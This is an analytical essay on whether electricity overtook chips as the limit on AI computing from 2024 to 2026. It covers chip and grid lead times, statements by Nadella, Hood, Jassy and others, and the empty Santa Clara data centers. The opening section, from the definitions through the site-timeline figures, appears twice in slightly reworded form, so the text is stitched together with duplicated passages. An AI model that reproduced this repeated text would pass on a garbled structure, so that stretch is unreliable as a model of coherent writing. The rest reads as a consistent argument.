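# Did power overtake chips as the limit on AI? The evidence for a claim made from 2024 to 2026

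## What an AI chip needs before it can run, and how to test the power claim

Modern AI systems run on specialized processors called AI chips, or accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Companies install them by the thousand in data centers, which supply electricity, cooling and network links. In 2023, the first full year of the boom that ChatGPT set off, buyers complained mainly that they could not get enough chips. From 2024 to 2026, a growing number of technology executives, banks and policy institutes said that electricity had replaced chips as the main limit on new computing capacity. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that he had chips he could not plug in. Chip makers, meanwhile, kept reporting that they could not fill their orders.

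Most of the argument concerns the United States, which held around 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). "Power is the bottleneck" can mean several things, and each requires different evidence. To tell them apart, readers need to know what has to happen between a chip order and a running server.

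### Power, energy and the size of the demand

Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which something uses electricity. Energy, measured in watt-hours, is the total amount it uses over a given time. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), about the output of one large nuclear reactor. A data center that drew 1 GW all year would use 8,760 gigawatt-hours of energy. Greater London used 34,800 gigawatt-hours in 2024, an average draw of just under 4 GW. Developers now plan 5 GW clusters of AI chips, each of which would use more electricity than the city does.

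The difference between power and energy matters because a grid has to match supply and demand at every moment. A region can generate plenty of energy over a year and still have no power to spare on the hottest afternoon in August. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a review of data-center power engineering, explains that when a new customer applies, grid operators generally compare the room left on their lines and substations with the customer's maximum draw at the annual peak.

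The usual figure for the whole industry comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing. In January 2026, it estimated that the world's AI data centers had reached about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch started with the number of chips sold by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, extrapolating part of the last quarter. It multiplied the number of each type of chip by that chip's maximum rated power draw, then multiplied the total by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. The result is a calculation of the power needed to run every chip sold at full power at the same time, not a measurement of the power used. Because it counts chips in warehouses the same as chips in use, it indicates the scale of demand but not whether the chips had electricity.

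### From chip order to running server

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes how several companies divide the work of chip making. Typically, Nvidia designs the processor, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it, one of three memory companies supplies the memory, and a contract manufacturer such as Hon Hai or Wistron builds the servers.

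TSMC prints many processors at a time on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. For advanced chips, the wafer spends around 14 to 20 weeks in the factory, according to a 2021 Semiconductor Industry Association account cited in *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that testing the wafer and cutting it up takes another one to four weeks.

During the same months, SK hynix, Samsung or Micron makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data. The market researcher TrendForce (2024) estimated that this takes more than two quarters from the start of the wafer to final packaging. Buyers therefore had to commit early. They had placed most orders for 2024 by March of that year, and most of those orders could not be cancelled.

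Packaging joins the processor and the memory on one base, so it cannot start until the memory arrives. Packaging, final assembly and testing together take about eight weeks. In total, a processor takes five to eight months to go from bare wafer to finished chip.

The chip then goes into a server, and the server into a rack, a cabinet about the size of a fridge. Futurum Group's *62% of Data Center Semiconductor Buyers Take 4 or More Months* (2026), a survey of 824 buyers in early 2026, gives some idea of how long this last stage takes. The most common answer was four to six months from purchase to first productive use, and only 6.2 percent of buyers took less than two. The respondents included ordinary companies as well as data-center operators, so hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta) may well be faster.

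All this assumes that TSMC has room for the order. If it does not, the order may have to wait for a new chip factory. A factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in remarks reproduced by the industry site SemiWiki.

Building a data center typically takes 18 to 36 months, according to Song and colleagues. For fitting-out, near the end, Epoch AI allows 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, which covers interior work, racks and network. Epoch uses this figure as a default when interpreting satellite images, and lengthens it when no cooling or power equipment is visible. A finished building with electricity and cooling connected, ready for servers, is called a powered shell, or "warm shell" in the trade.

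Electricity reaches the building through a substation, where transformers lower the transmission line's high voltage to a level the site can use. Large transformers are made to order. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the wait for one in North America now averages more than two years and can reach five, up from about one year before the pandemic.

Connecting a site to the grid begins with a study. The utility or grid operator simulates the grid at peak demand with the new customer on it, lists the lines and equipment that would overload, and quotes a price for upgrading them. If the customer accepts, the utility builds the upgrades and then begins supplying power, at which point the site is "energized". Estimates of how long this takes vary widely. The trade magazine Electrical Contractor says the wait for utility power grew from 12–18 months in 2022 to four years or more. Phillips-Robins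 and colleagues, drawing on the International Energy Agency and local reporting, give one to three years for the United States as a whole and up to seven for northern Virginia, the world's largest data-center cluster. Song and colleagues list two and a half years for Dallas and ten for Amsterdam and Tokyo. Some of the variation is geographic, and some is probably because the sources start counting at different points in the process.

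A power plant has to supply the connection. An existing plant is enough if it has spare output when demand peaks. A new plant has to wait in a separate queue. American projects above 20 MW faced a median wait of 30 months for approval in 2024, and then another 35 months before they began commercial operation. A developer can also install generators on its own land, which usually takes one to two years, though large gas turbines now take two to three years or more to arrive.

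These durations overlap, and companies do not build on average sites. Phillips-Robins and colleagues took 20 large American AI data centers from Epoch's database and measured the time from announcement or first construction to first operation, using planned dates for unfinished sites. The average was 13 months for sites that relied on on-site generation and 25 for sites that relied on the grid. They raised these figures to 18 and 30 for their model, partly because queues have lengthened and partly because the database may overrepresent unusually fast projects. I would add that developers look for places where they can get power soonest, so little can be inferred from these projects about how long everyone else is waiting.

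## What an AI chip needs before it can run, and how to test the power claim

Modern AI systems run on specialized processors called AI chips, or accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Companies install them by the thousand in data centers, which supply electricity, cooling and network links. In 2023, the first full year of the boom that ChatGPT set off, buyers complained mainly that they could not get enough chips. From 2024 to 2026, a growing number of technology executives, banks and policy institutes said that electricity had replaced chips as the main limit on new computing capacity. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that he had chips he could not plug in. Meanwhile, chip makers kept reporting that they could not keep up with demand.

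Most of the argument concerns the United States, which held around 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). "Power is the bottleneck" can mean several things, which require different evidence. To tell them apart, readers need to know something about what has to happen between a chip order and a running server.

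### Power, energy and the size of the demand

Power is the rate at which something uses electricity, measured in watts, and energy is the total it uses over a given time, measured in watt-hours. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), about the output of one large nuclear reactor. A data center that drew 1 GW all year would use 8,760 gigawatt-hours. Greater London used 34,800 gigawatt-hours in 2024, an average of just under 4 GW, so a 5 GW cluster of AI chips would use more electricity than the city does.

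The difference matters because a grid has to match supply and demand at every moment. A region can generate plenty of energy over a year and still have no power to spare on the hottest afternoon in August. *From Grid to Chip*, a review of data-center power engineering by Song, Kong and colleagues (2026), explains that when a new customer applies, grid operators generally compare the room left on their lines and substations with the customer's maximum draw at the annual peak.

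A common reference for the size of the whole industry is an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing. In January 2026, Epoch put the capacity of the world's AI data centers at about 30 GW at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. It started with the number of chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had sold, extrapolating part of the last quarter. It multiplied each chip by its maximum rated power draw, then multiplied the total by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. The result is a calculation of the power needed to run every chip sold at full load at the same time, not a measurement of power used. It counts chips in warehouses the same as chips in use, so it indicates the scale of demand but not whether the chips had electricity.

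### From chip order to running server

Typically, Nvidia designs the processor, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it, one of three memory companies supplies the memory, and a contract manufacturer such as Hon Hai or Wistron builds the servers (*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, 2026).

TSMC prints many processors at a time on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A wafer of advanced chips spends around 14 to 20 weeks in the factory, according to a 2021 Semiconductor Industry Association account cited in *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that testing the wafer and cutting it up takes another one to four weeks.

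During the same months, SK hynix, Samsung or Micron makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data. The market researcher TrendForce (2024) estimated that making HBM takes more than two quarters from the start of the wafer to final packaging. Buyers therefore had to order early, and by March 2024 they had placed most of that year's orders, largely on terms that ruled out cancelling.

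Packaging joins the processor and the memory on one base, so it cannot start until the memory has arrived. Packaging, final assembly and testing together take about eight weeks. In total, a processor takes five to eight months to go from bare wafer to finished chip.

The chip then goes into a server, and the server into a rack, a cabinet about the size of a fridge. Futurum Group's *62% of Data Center Semiconductor Buyers Take 4 or More Months* (2026), a survey of 824 buyers in early 2026, gives some idea of how long this last stage takes. The most common time from purchase to first productive use was four to six months, and only 6.2 percent of buyers took less than two. The respondents included ordinary companies as well as data-center operators, so hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta) may well be faster.

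All this assumes that TSMC has room for the order. If it does not, the wait is far longer because a new factory has to be built. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that building a chip factory takes two to three years and reaching full output takes one to two more, in remarks reproduced by the industry site SemiWiki.

Building a data center typically takes 18 to 36 months, according to Song and colleagues. Epoch AI allows 150 days for fitting out the building, from a finished roof to first operation, which covers interior work, racks and network. Epoch uses this default when estimating site timelines from satellite images, and lengthens it when there is no sign of cooling or power equipment. A finished building with electricity and cooling connected, ready for servers, is a powered shell, known in the trade as a "warm shell".

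Electricity reaches the building through a substation, where transformers lower the transmission line's high voltage to a level the site can use. Manufacturers build large transformers to order. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the average wait in North America is now more than two years, up from about one year before the pandemic, and that waits can reach five years.

Connecting a site to the grid begins with a study, in which the utility or grid operator simulates the grid at peak demand with the new customer on it, lists the lines and equipment that would overload, and quotes a price for upgrading them. If the customer accepts, the utility builds the upgrades and then begins to supply the site, which is called energization. Estimates of how long this takes vary with location and probably also with when each source starts counting. The trade magazine Electrical Contractor reports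 that the wait for utility power grew from 12–18 months in 2022 to four years or more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, drawing on the International Energy Agency and local reporting, give one to three years for the United States as a whole and up to seven for northern Virginia. Song and colleagues list two and a half years for Dallas and ten for Amsterdam and Tokyo.

A power plant must supply the connection. An existing plant will do if it has spare output at peak demand. A new plant has to go through a separate queue. In 2024, American projects above 20 MW faced a median wait of 30 months for approval, then another 35 months before they began commercial operation. A developer can also put generators on its own land. On-site generation usually takes one to two years to procure, though large gas turbines now take two to three years or more to arrive.

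Many of these steps overlap, and developers look for sites where power can come soonest, so the wait at the sites they build on is a poor guide to the wait elsewhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues took 20 large American AI data centers from Epoch's database and measured the time from announcement or first construction to first operation, using planned dates for unfinished sites. The average was 13 months for sites that relied on on-site generation and 25 months for sites that relied on the grid. For their own model, they raised these figures to 18 and 30 months, partly because queues have lengthened and partly because the database may overrepresent unusually fast projects.

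A chip takes about a year to go from wafer to running in a data center, while a site takes two or more years to get ready. A company therefore has to commit to the site first and time the chips to arrive when it is ready. But chips arrive that quickly only while the factories have spare capacity. Once the factories are full, additional chips take three to five years, which is no faster than a slow grid connection.

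### Four things the claim can mean

A speaker who calls power the bottleneck may mean that the country has too little generation, with too few power plants to meet peak demand once the new data centers are running. The solution is to build more plants or use less electricity at the peak. Epoch AI calls advanced wafers a "softer constraint" than memory, because AI companies used only about 11 percent of them and could get more by outbidding other buyers. Electricity looks like a soft constraint for the same reasons. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that AI accounts for only a few percent of American electricity consumption. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that electricity generally costs an American AI data center less than 10 percent of its revenue, so its owner can outbid almost any other buyer.

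Money helps less if the problem is grid connections. Power plants may have output to spare while the lines, transformers or paperwork needed to deliver it are missing, and grid operators mostly grant connections first come, first served, at little cost to the applicant. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that this is the problem in the US and that there is no energy shortage. Its example is the data center that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in Memphis in 2024. The site could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid at first, so xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines next to it. xAI was able to get fuel and turbines before it could get a large enough grid connection.

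The complaint can also be about a shortage of powered shells. Late grid connections can cause this shortage, but so can a lack of electricians, cooling equipment or switchgear inside the building. A company may call any of these a power problem, though only some involve the grid.

A city council, county or utility can also refuse a project when electricity is available, and its reasons may have nothing to do with electricity. Song and colleagues mention a utility authority near Detroit that suspended the water supply to one data center for twelve months in 2026. They also report pauses on new connections in Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands. These are harder to classify, because the stated reason in Amsterdam was that the grid had no room left. New power plants would not help in the Detroit case, and perhaps would not help much in Amsterdam.

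### What to expect if power was binding

Economists call an input a binding constraint if more of it, with everything else unchanged, would raise output. Here, output is the amount of computing in operation. Suppose a company owns chips that need 100 MW but has powered shells for only 80 MW. Another 10 MW of powered shells would let it run more chips, whereas additional chips would go into storage, so power is the binding constraint. If the company instead gained 30 MW of powered shells, it would have room for 110 MW of chips but own only 100 MW, so chips would be the binding constraint.

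A company that plans well schedules its chips and power to arrive together, so a small change in the supply of either can switch which one is the limit. In that position, a little more of one adds little without more of the other. The limit can also differ between companies in the same month, and between this year and five years from now.

If power was limiting the whole industry and chips were plentiful, large numbers of chips should have sat idle for months because they had no electricity.

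If power were the limit, chip prices should have fallen too, since a buyer with nowhere to plug in new chips stops ordering or resells. Rents are harder to interpret because the hourly price of a chip in a working data center covers both the chip and its power connection, so it can stay high while uninstalled chips pile up. Rents on old chips are a clearer test, because they should drop fast if power is scarce. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 percent a year, so an owner short of power has good reason to replace old chips with new ones, while an owner short of chips would keep the old ones running.

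Companies should also have paid a lot to get power early. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, a one-year delay takes $543 million off the value of a 100 MW American data center worth roughly $10 billion over its life, while doubling its electricity price takes off $441 million. But the model assumes that the chips are available. Once full, the site at first brings in nearly $200 million a month in revenue. A company that expected its chips late would gain nothing from early power, so a high payment suggests that the company expected to have them in time. It is harder to infer how severe the power shortage was, because with this much revenue at stake, companies can be willing to pay a large premium even in a mild shortage.

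The most direct test of the power claim is whether computing grew wherever someone added power. If racks fill a new hall within the five months or so that fitting-out takes, power was probably the site's limit. If the hall has electricity and cooling but stays empty much longer, the limit was probably something else. Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that China has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make, so more power plants there would not add computing.

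### Why an idle chip proves little

Idle chips get the most attention of these signs, but they are the weakest evidence on their own. They show that the chips arrived before there was a place to run them. For example, a buyer might order chips perhaps a year ahead, often without the option to cancel, and then the building is finished six months late. The chips sit unused in the meantime, but the same buyer may be short of chips again by the next spring. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that chips usually arrive at the end of construction, which keeps the waste small, but they expect more chips to end up in warehouses if long-term contracts fix delivery dates in advance.

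Chips also sit idle for reasons unrelated to electricity. Nvidia had roughly 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites. Epoch says Nvidia was probably waiting for permission to export them to China.

A lack of idle chips doesn't prove that power was plentiful either, because a buyer who expects a power shortage orders fewer chips. TSMC's chief executive told investors that cloud companies had said to him that they began working on their power supply five or six years earlier, and that silicon was now their bottleneck (TSMC, 2026). He sells silicon and they want more of it, so both had some interest in saying this. If it is true, those companies would have no idle chips, but neither would a rival that had failed to secure power and had cut its chip orders to match. The way to tell them apart would be to offer each another 10,000 chips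 for delivery next month and see which one accepted.

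## What executives said about idle chips and scarce power

Most of what the public knows about idle chips comes from executives talking on podcasts, at conferences and on quarterly earnings calls. Hardly any of them gave a figure. The complaint changed several times between 2024 and 2026, and people used the word "GPUs" for different things, so this section presents the statements chronologically.

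### Forecasts first, then complaints

The claim began as a forecast, not a report of chips already in storage. In late February 2024, Elon Musk told the Bosch Connected World conference that the chip shortage was giving way to a shortage of transformers, and that by 2025 companies would not find enough electricity to run all their chips. In April, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that GPUs had become easier to get and that energy would limit companies before money did. He blamed much of this on the time it takes to get permits for power plants and transmission lines.

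In December 2024, Nadella said in a podcast interview that Microsoft was already short of power, not chips, and that he expected the shortage to ease during 2025.

Two months later, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that his company was "out of GPUs" and had to release its GPT-4.5 model in stages. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier statement, even though Microsoft supplied most of OpenAI's computing at the time. OpenAI rented its chips, so it could run out of GPUs either because its suppliers lacked chips or because they lacked powered space to install them. Altman also said that tens of thousands more GPUs would arrive the following week, so space and power for those must have been nearly ready.

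The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, stated the claim most strongly. Its 2025 paper, *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Its main evidence is that data-center developers care more about how soon a site can get electricity ("speed to power") than about its price or access to land. The paper points to xAI's rented gas generators in Memphis, whose electricity cost far more per unit than a large grid-connected plant's. It also says that hyperscalers could not power the chips they already owned, but gives no figure and names no company.

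Developers' behavior is decent evidence that power took them the longest to obtain. It is weaker evidence about chips, because many developers never buy any. They sell or lease powered buildings to tenants who bring their own servers. Such a developer would call power the bottleneck even in a year when its tenants were badly short of chips.

Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, which does buy chips, hedged more. In July 2025, he told investors that power was the biggest single constraint, but that chips and other components also ran short at times. In October, he said the bottleneck might move to chips at some point.

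### What Nadella said

Nadella's best-known remark comes from BG2's *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella*, a podcast episode recorded on October 30, 2025. The host, Brad Gerstner, an investor and OpenAI shareholder, had just asked Nadella and Altman to agree that there was almost no chance of excess computing capacity in the next two to three years.

Nadella answered that nobody could predict the cycles of supply and demand. He said the biggest current issue was power, and whether a company could build fast enough close to it. A company that could not "may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory", he said, and "that is my problem today". He said chips were not in short supply, but he did not have "warm shells to plug into".

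The first half of this is conditional and the second half is a statement of fact, but it is not clear what "that" refers to. Nadella may have meant that Microsoft had many chips it could not use, or that it could not build fast enough near power. In the second case, Microsoft might have cut its chip orders to match and had few chips idle. I lean toward the first reading because he had just mentioned the chips, but his next sentence fits either.

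Press reports tended to remove the doubt. The headline of TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* keeps the "may", but the article states as fact that Microsoft has the chips in inventory. The article also omits the sentence between "that is my problem today" and the words about building speed. A reader of the article would not know that the remark could be taken two ways.

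Nadella did not say how many chips were idle, where they were or how long they had been there, and he did not say that the country was short of electricity. A warm shell needs both power and cooling, so Microsoft could have been short of warm shells because substations, buildings or chillers were late. He named power first, and the grid was presumably part of the problem, but his remark would also fit if Microsoft had started construction too late.

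He told Gerstner that companies were short of computing because they had not been very good at projecting demand. A site takes two years or more to get ready, so a company that underestimated demand in 2023 would be short of powered buildings in 2025 even if electricity had been easy to get.

The conversation also shows how loosely people in the industry talk about GPUs. Moments before Nadella said chips were not the problem, Gerstner had said Microsoft and Google would both have grown faster with more GPUs, and Nadella did not object. Gerstner probably meant GPUs in operation, which can be limited by a shortage of either chips or powered buildings.

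### How short Microsoft was, and for how long

Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, had said much the same thing more carefully the day before the podcast. She told analysts on Microsoft's October 29, 2025 call that over the past few years the company had been short of "the space or the power" for GPUs and CPUs (ordinary processors), and not really short of the chips themselves. Her remark should be read with caution because she did not say how much of the shortage was space and how much was power.

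An analyst asked her how much revenue Microsoft had lost. She said this was hard to quantify, and that Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, could have grown faster. Azure took most of the shortfall because Microsoft prioritized its own products, such as the Copilot assistant, and its researchers.

The length of the shortage is easier to establish, because Hood kept postponing its expected end. In January 2025, she expected supply to be roughly in line with demand by the end of June. In April, she said some constraints would last beyond June. In July, she extended them to the end of the year, and in October to at least June 2026. "I thought we were going to catch up," she said on the October call. "We are not." She attributed this to demand rising in many places at once. A slow grid could have contributed, but delays caused by higher demand than forecast are not in themselves evidence that electricity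 was the limit.

Microsoft had also made the shortage worse, or at least had not done all it could to prevent it. In February and March 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled some data-center leases and abandoned projects that would have used about 2 GW. In April, the company confirmed that it was slowing or pausing some early-stage projects, including a $1 billion plan in Ohio. Most of this capacity would probably have arrived too late to help in October 2025. Still, a company that believed electricity was its industry's scarcest resource would have had good reason to keep every powered site it could get.

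Nadella defended this kind of restraint on the October call. He said Microsoft preferred to buy some of Nvidia's chips each year as they improved, rather than buy one version and "load up for all the gigawatts we have". He also said that Microsoft turned down business that was too concentrated in one customer, one place or one type of computing, and that he felt better the day after each refusal. So Microsoft's growth depended partly on which customers it was willing to serve, although it is easier to be choosy when capacity is short.

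Two statements from Microsoft suggest that its pile of idle chips was not very large. On the same call, Hood announced that the company would spend more on GPUs and CPUs, which would be an odd decision if warehouses were full and no new buildings were coming. In July 2026, she told analysts that Microsoft could buy its most expensive components late and slow its purchases if demand fell, though this flexibility must have limits because memory makers need firm orders well ahead. Together, the statements suggest to me a backlog of months, made up of chips that already had buildings assigned to them. Microsoft could disprove this by disclosing how many chips were idle.

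Microsoft was still building data centers. In November 2025, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI* described Fairwater, a group of linked data centers that each have hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's newest chips. Their combined planned capacity was more than 2 GW. Microsoft could evidently find that much power for sites it had planned early enough.

### The complaint widens in 2026

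In February 2026, an analyst asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, what kept him up at night. Pichai said computing capacity, and listed power, land and supply chains as the constraints on it. Unlike Nadella, he did not rule out chips as a constraint.

On Microsoft's call of July 29, 2026, Hood said that demand exceeded supply "in a relatively extreme moment". When an analyst asked about the constraints, she talked about efficiency and speed of installation. Over the previous 90 days, Microsoft had shortened the time it took to plug in processors, and customers had quickly paid for the extra capacity. If better procedures could bring capacity into service sooner, part of the earlier delay came from Microsoft's handling of equipment rather than the grid. Hood also said that components had become more expensive.

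Microsoft's spending moved in the same direction. Short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs, made up about half of its $34.9 billion of capital spending in the quarter to September 2025 and about two thirds of $41 billion in the quarter to June 2026. In the quarter to September 2026, they made up about three quarters of $45.2 billion, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. Spending on these assets therefore rose from around $17 billion to around $34 billion in a year.

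Microsoft added 24 data centers in that last quarter, but its spending figures overstate how far it had moved from putting up buildings to filling them with chips. Memory and storage cost more in 2026, so some of the extra money bought no extra computing. An accounting change also makes the share for September 2026 hard to compare with the earlier ones. In July, Microsoft began to assume that its data centers would last 25 years instead of 15, which moved many future building leases out of capital spending and so made the share spent on chips look larger.

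Delays also continued. Hood said in October 2026 that third-party capacity had arrived later than expected, which had held down the quarter's spending, according to *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026). Demand still exceeded supply. In that account, she did not say whether the suppliers had been waiting for electricity, equipment or builders.

Amazon's Jassy said on October 29, 2026 that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers took up the capacity almost as fast, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. That rate is about 6,200 chips a day, or 2.25 million a year. If each chip needed 2 kilowatts including cooling and networking, a round number used only for illustration, Amazon would be adding about 12 MW a day, or 4.5 GW a year. A company that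 could not get power could not install chips at this rate, but the figure does not show whether more power or more chips would have let Amazon go faster.

Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon earnings preview* that Jassy had also said Amazon's cloud capacity was booked for 2026 and most of 2027. This is evidence of strong demand, but it is equally consistent with a shortage of chips or of sites.

The banks had become more certain than the companies they finance that power was limiting AI. In October 2026, Jason Tofsky of Goldman Sachs called power "probably the forever bottleneck", in a report described in *The AI race is hitting an energy wall* (Mills, 2026). The report linked most of the stalled projects it counted to local opposition, which more power plants would not necessarily overcome. Some analysts disagreed that power was the limit, including Epoch AI, which argues that American companies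 can get the power they need if they pay for it.

### What the speakers had to gain

A power shortage is a convenient explanation for a cloud company with idle chips. Investors worried throughout this period that the industry was building too much, and idle chips would normally support that worry. But if the chips are idle because there is nowhere to plug them in, they suggest strong demand. Hood mentioned space and power in October 2025 after an analyst asked whether the industry was in a bubble. Nadella made his remark a day later, after Gerstner asked about a glut. Both had an obvious reason to prefer an explanation that implied unmet demand.

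However, the explanation also makes the company look bad. An idle chip loses value every month, and an executive who admits to having one is admitting that the company bought it too early or built too late. Hood admitted that she had expected to catch up and had not, and Nadella admitted that the industry had been bad at forecasting. Neither statement reflected well on the person who made it. I give these admissions more weight than the remark about inventory, because it is hard to see what Microsoft gained from them.

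AI labs want governments to help provide cheap computing. OpenAI asked the US government to commit to 100 GW of new generating capacity a year, which is much easier to justify if electricity is what limits AI. Zuckerberg's 2024 complaint about permits served Meta's interests in a similar way. CSIS doesn't sell computing, but its paper also argues for policy, recommending that the government organize permitting and its emergency powers around getting power online quickly.

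On the BG2 episode, however, Altman said he was certain that a glut of computing would come at some point, possibly within two to three years. He had good reason to play that risk down, since OpenAI had by then made commitments that Gerstner put at $1.4 trillion. He also said that it makes little sense to talk about demand for computing without naming a price, which applies to most of the statements in this section. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, he said, people would use much more than a hundred times as much. A company's claim that demand exceeds supply therefore depends on its prices as well as its supply, since a high enough price would eliminate the excess demand.

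Customers with nowhere to plug in chips should buy fewer of them, so Nvidia had good reason to deny that chips were piling up. Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors in November 2025 that cloud providers were sold out and that the GPUs already installed were fully in use. Gerstner reported on BG2 that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, saw virtually no chance of a glut for two to three years. But Nvidia can also benefit from scarce power. Huang has often argued that a buyer with a fixed number of megawatts earns the most by using them for the most efficient chips, which are usually the newest and most expensive.

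Amazon may soon have both sets of interests. It plans to sell its Trainium chips outside its cloud from the end of 2027, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn's account of the October 2026 call. Jassy said customers had asked for this. A company that could make more chips than it could house would have another reason to sell them, but nothing he said shows that this was Amazon's reason.

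Musk's interests are just as mixed. He buys chips for xAI, and Tesla sells large batteries to utilities and data centers, so a power shortage hurts xAI and brings business to Tesla.

Investors and banks profit from the buildout itself, banks by arranging the financing. Tofsky runs Goldman's investment banking for digital infrastructure, and a report from the bank forecasts about $7.6 trillion of capital spending on computing, data centers and power between 2026 and 2031. Yet the report also treats power as the biggest risk to that spending and warns that returns may come late, which a bank would not normally tell people it hopes will lend. Gerstner, as a shareholder in OpenAI, had an interest in hearing that a glut was unlikely.

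American utilities generally earn a regulated return on the money they invest in lines and power plants. Large forecasts of data-center demand help them persuade regulators to approve more investment, and Mills reports that their capital plans for 2026 to 2030 total $1.3 trillion. A utility gains less by admitting that it cannot connect a customer for five years, because the customer may then build its own power plant and the regulator may ask about the delay.

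### Why a motive settles little, and which figures would help

These motives make the statements less informative, but they don't show that any of them are false. A company that is short of power will want faster permits, and will say so, for the same reasons as one that is only pretending. If Microsoft would have blamed power in October 2025 whether or not power was the problem, its doing so should hardly change anyone's mind in either direction. A statement is useful when the speaker would have been unlikely to make it if it were untrue, as with Hood's repeated postponements, or when it contains something outsiders can check.

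The most useful disclosure would be a table showing how long idle chips have been waiting. If a company had 100,000 chips that had waited less than two months, the wait could be normal installation time. If they had waited nine months, and the company could name the buildings they were meant for, Nadella's remark would have much stronger support. Existing accounts are far less detailed. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta publish the value of property they have not yet put into service, but the figure combines half-built halls with servers and does not give the reason for the wait. Microsoft discloses the value of data-center leases it has signed that have not yet begun, which shows how much space is coming but not whether it is late.

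For each delayed site, a company could also publish the dates when it asked the utility for power, when the utility had promised it, when the power arrived and when the building was ready to use it. The connection caused the delay if the building was finished before the power arrived, but not if the power came first. Utilities already hold half of these dates and would be a useful check on the companies, since neither side much wants to be blamed for the other's delays.

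Finally, chip orders would show what the companies believed when they were not speaking to investors. A buyer will ask Nvidia to deliver its chips later if it expects to have nowhere to put them, or sooner if it expects to have room. Nvidia knows which buyers made which requests in late 2025, but it has not published them and has little reason to.

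## Finished buildings without power, late projects and cancelled ones

For a few data centers, outsiders know roughly when the building was ready and when the utility expected to supply it with power. The best-known examples are two buildings in Santa Clara, California.

### The empty buildings in Santa Clara

*Data centers in Nvidia's hometown stand empty awaiting power* (Gittelsohn and Ma, 2025) reported in November 2025 that two data centers in Santa Clara stood empty and might stay that way for years, because the city's utility, Silicon Valley Power, could not yet supply all the power they needed. Digital Realty, one of the world's largest data-center landlords, applied to build the first, a four-story building, in 2019. Stack Infrastructure sought planning approval for the second, which is nearby, in 2021. Each has room for 48 MW of computing equipment.

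The utility's network did not have enough capacity. Silicon Valley Power was spending $450 million on an upgrade it expected to finish in 2028, and Stack expected new power to arrive through 2027. If Digital Realty has to wait until 2028, that will be nine years after its application, though construction took up some of that time. The city had little reason to stall, since the utility pays about $33 million a year into the city's general fund, about $16 million of which comes from data centers, according to a City of Santa Clara fact sheet.

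This is good evidence for slow grid connections, but it is less clear-cut than it looked in the headlines. Stack's brochure listed 12 MW "for immediate lease", a quarter of the building's eventual capacity. If that power was available, a quarter of the building was empty for some other reason, such as the lack of a tenant. Digital Realty said it was working to get its "remaining power" by the end of 2025, well before the utility's upgrade was due. But brochures and company statements tend to be optimistic, and GovTech reported that Stack did not expect power until 2027.

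Digital Realty's building had no chips waiting for power either. According to GovTech, the company had finished the exterior but had not installed any equipment. A landlord can afford to build a shell early. Digital Realty told Gittelsohn and Ma that a bare shell costs 20 to 25 percent of a finished data center, and that its finished American sites average $13.3 million per megawatt. At that average, a 48 MW site would cost about $640 million, including $130 million to $160 million for the shell, though Silicon Valley prices are higher. That is a lot of money to leave idle, but far less than the cost of filling the building with chips. "Sometimes we're a little early", the company's spokesman said. An empty shell may therefore be a deliberate bet on getting power later rather than a plan that went wrong.

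The two sites are also small. Together they would hold 96 MW of equipment, compared with the roughly 30 GW that Epoch AI estimated for the world's AI data centers at the end of 2025. They were meant for customers who need computers nearby, such as high-frequency traders and operators of self-driving cars. A company training a large AI model can usually use a site in Texas instead.

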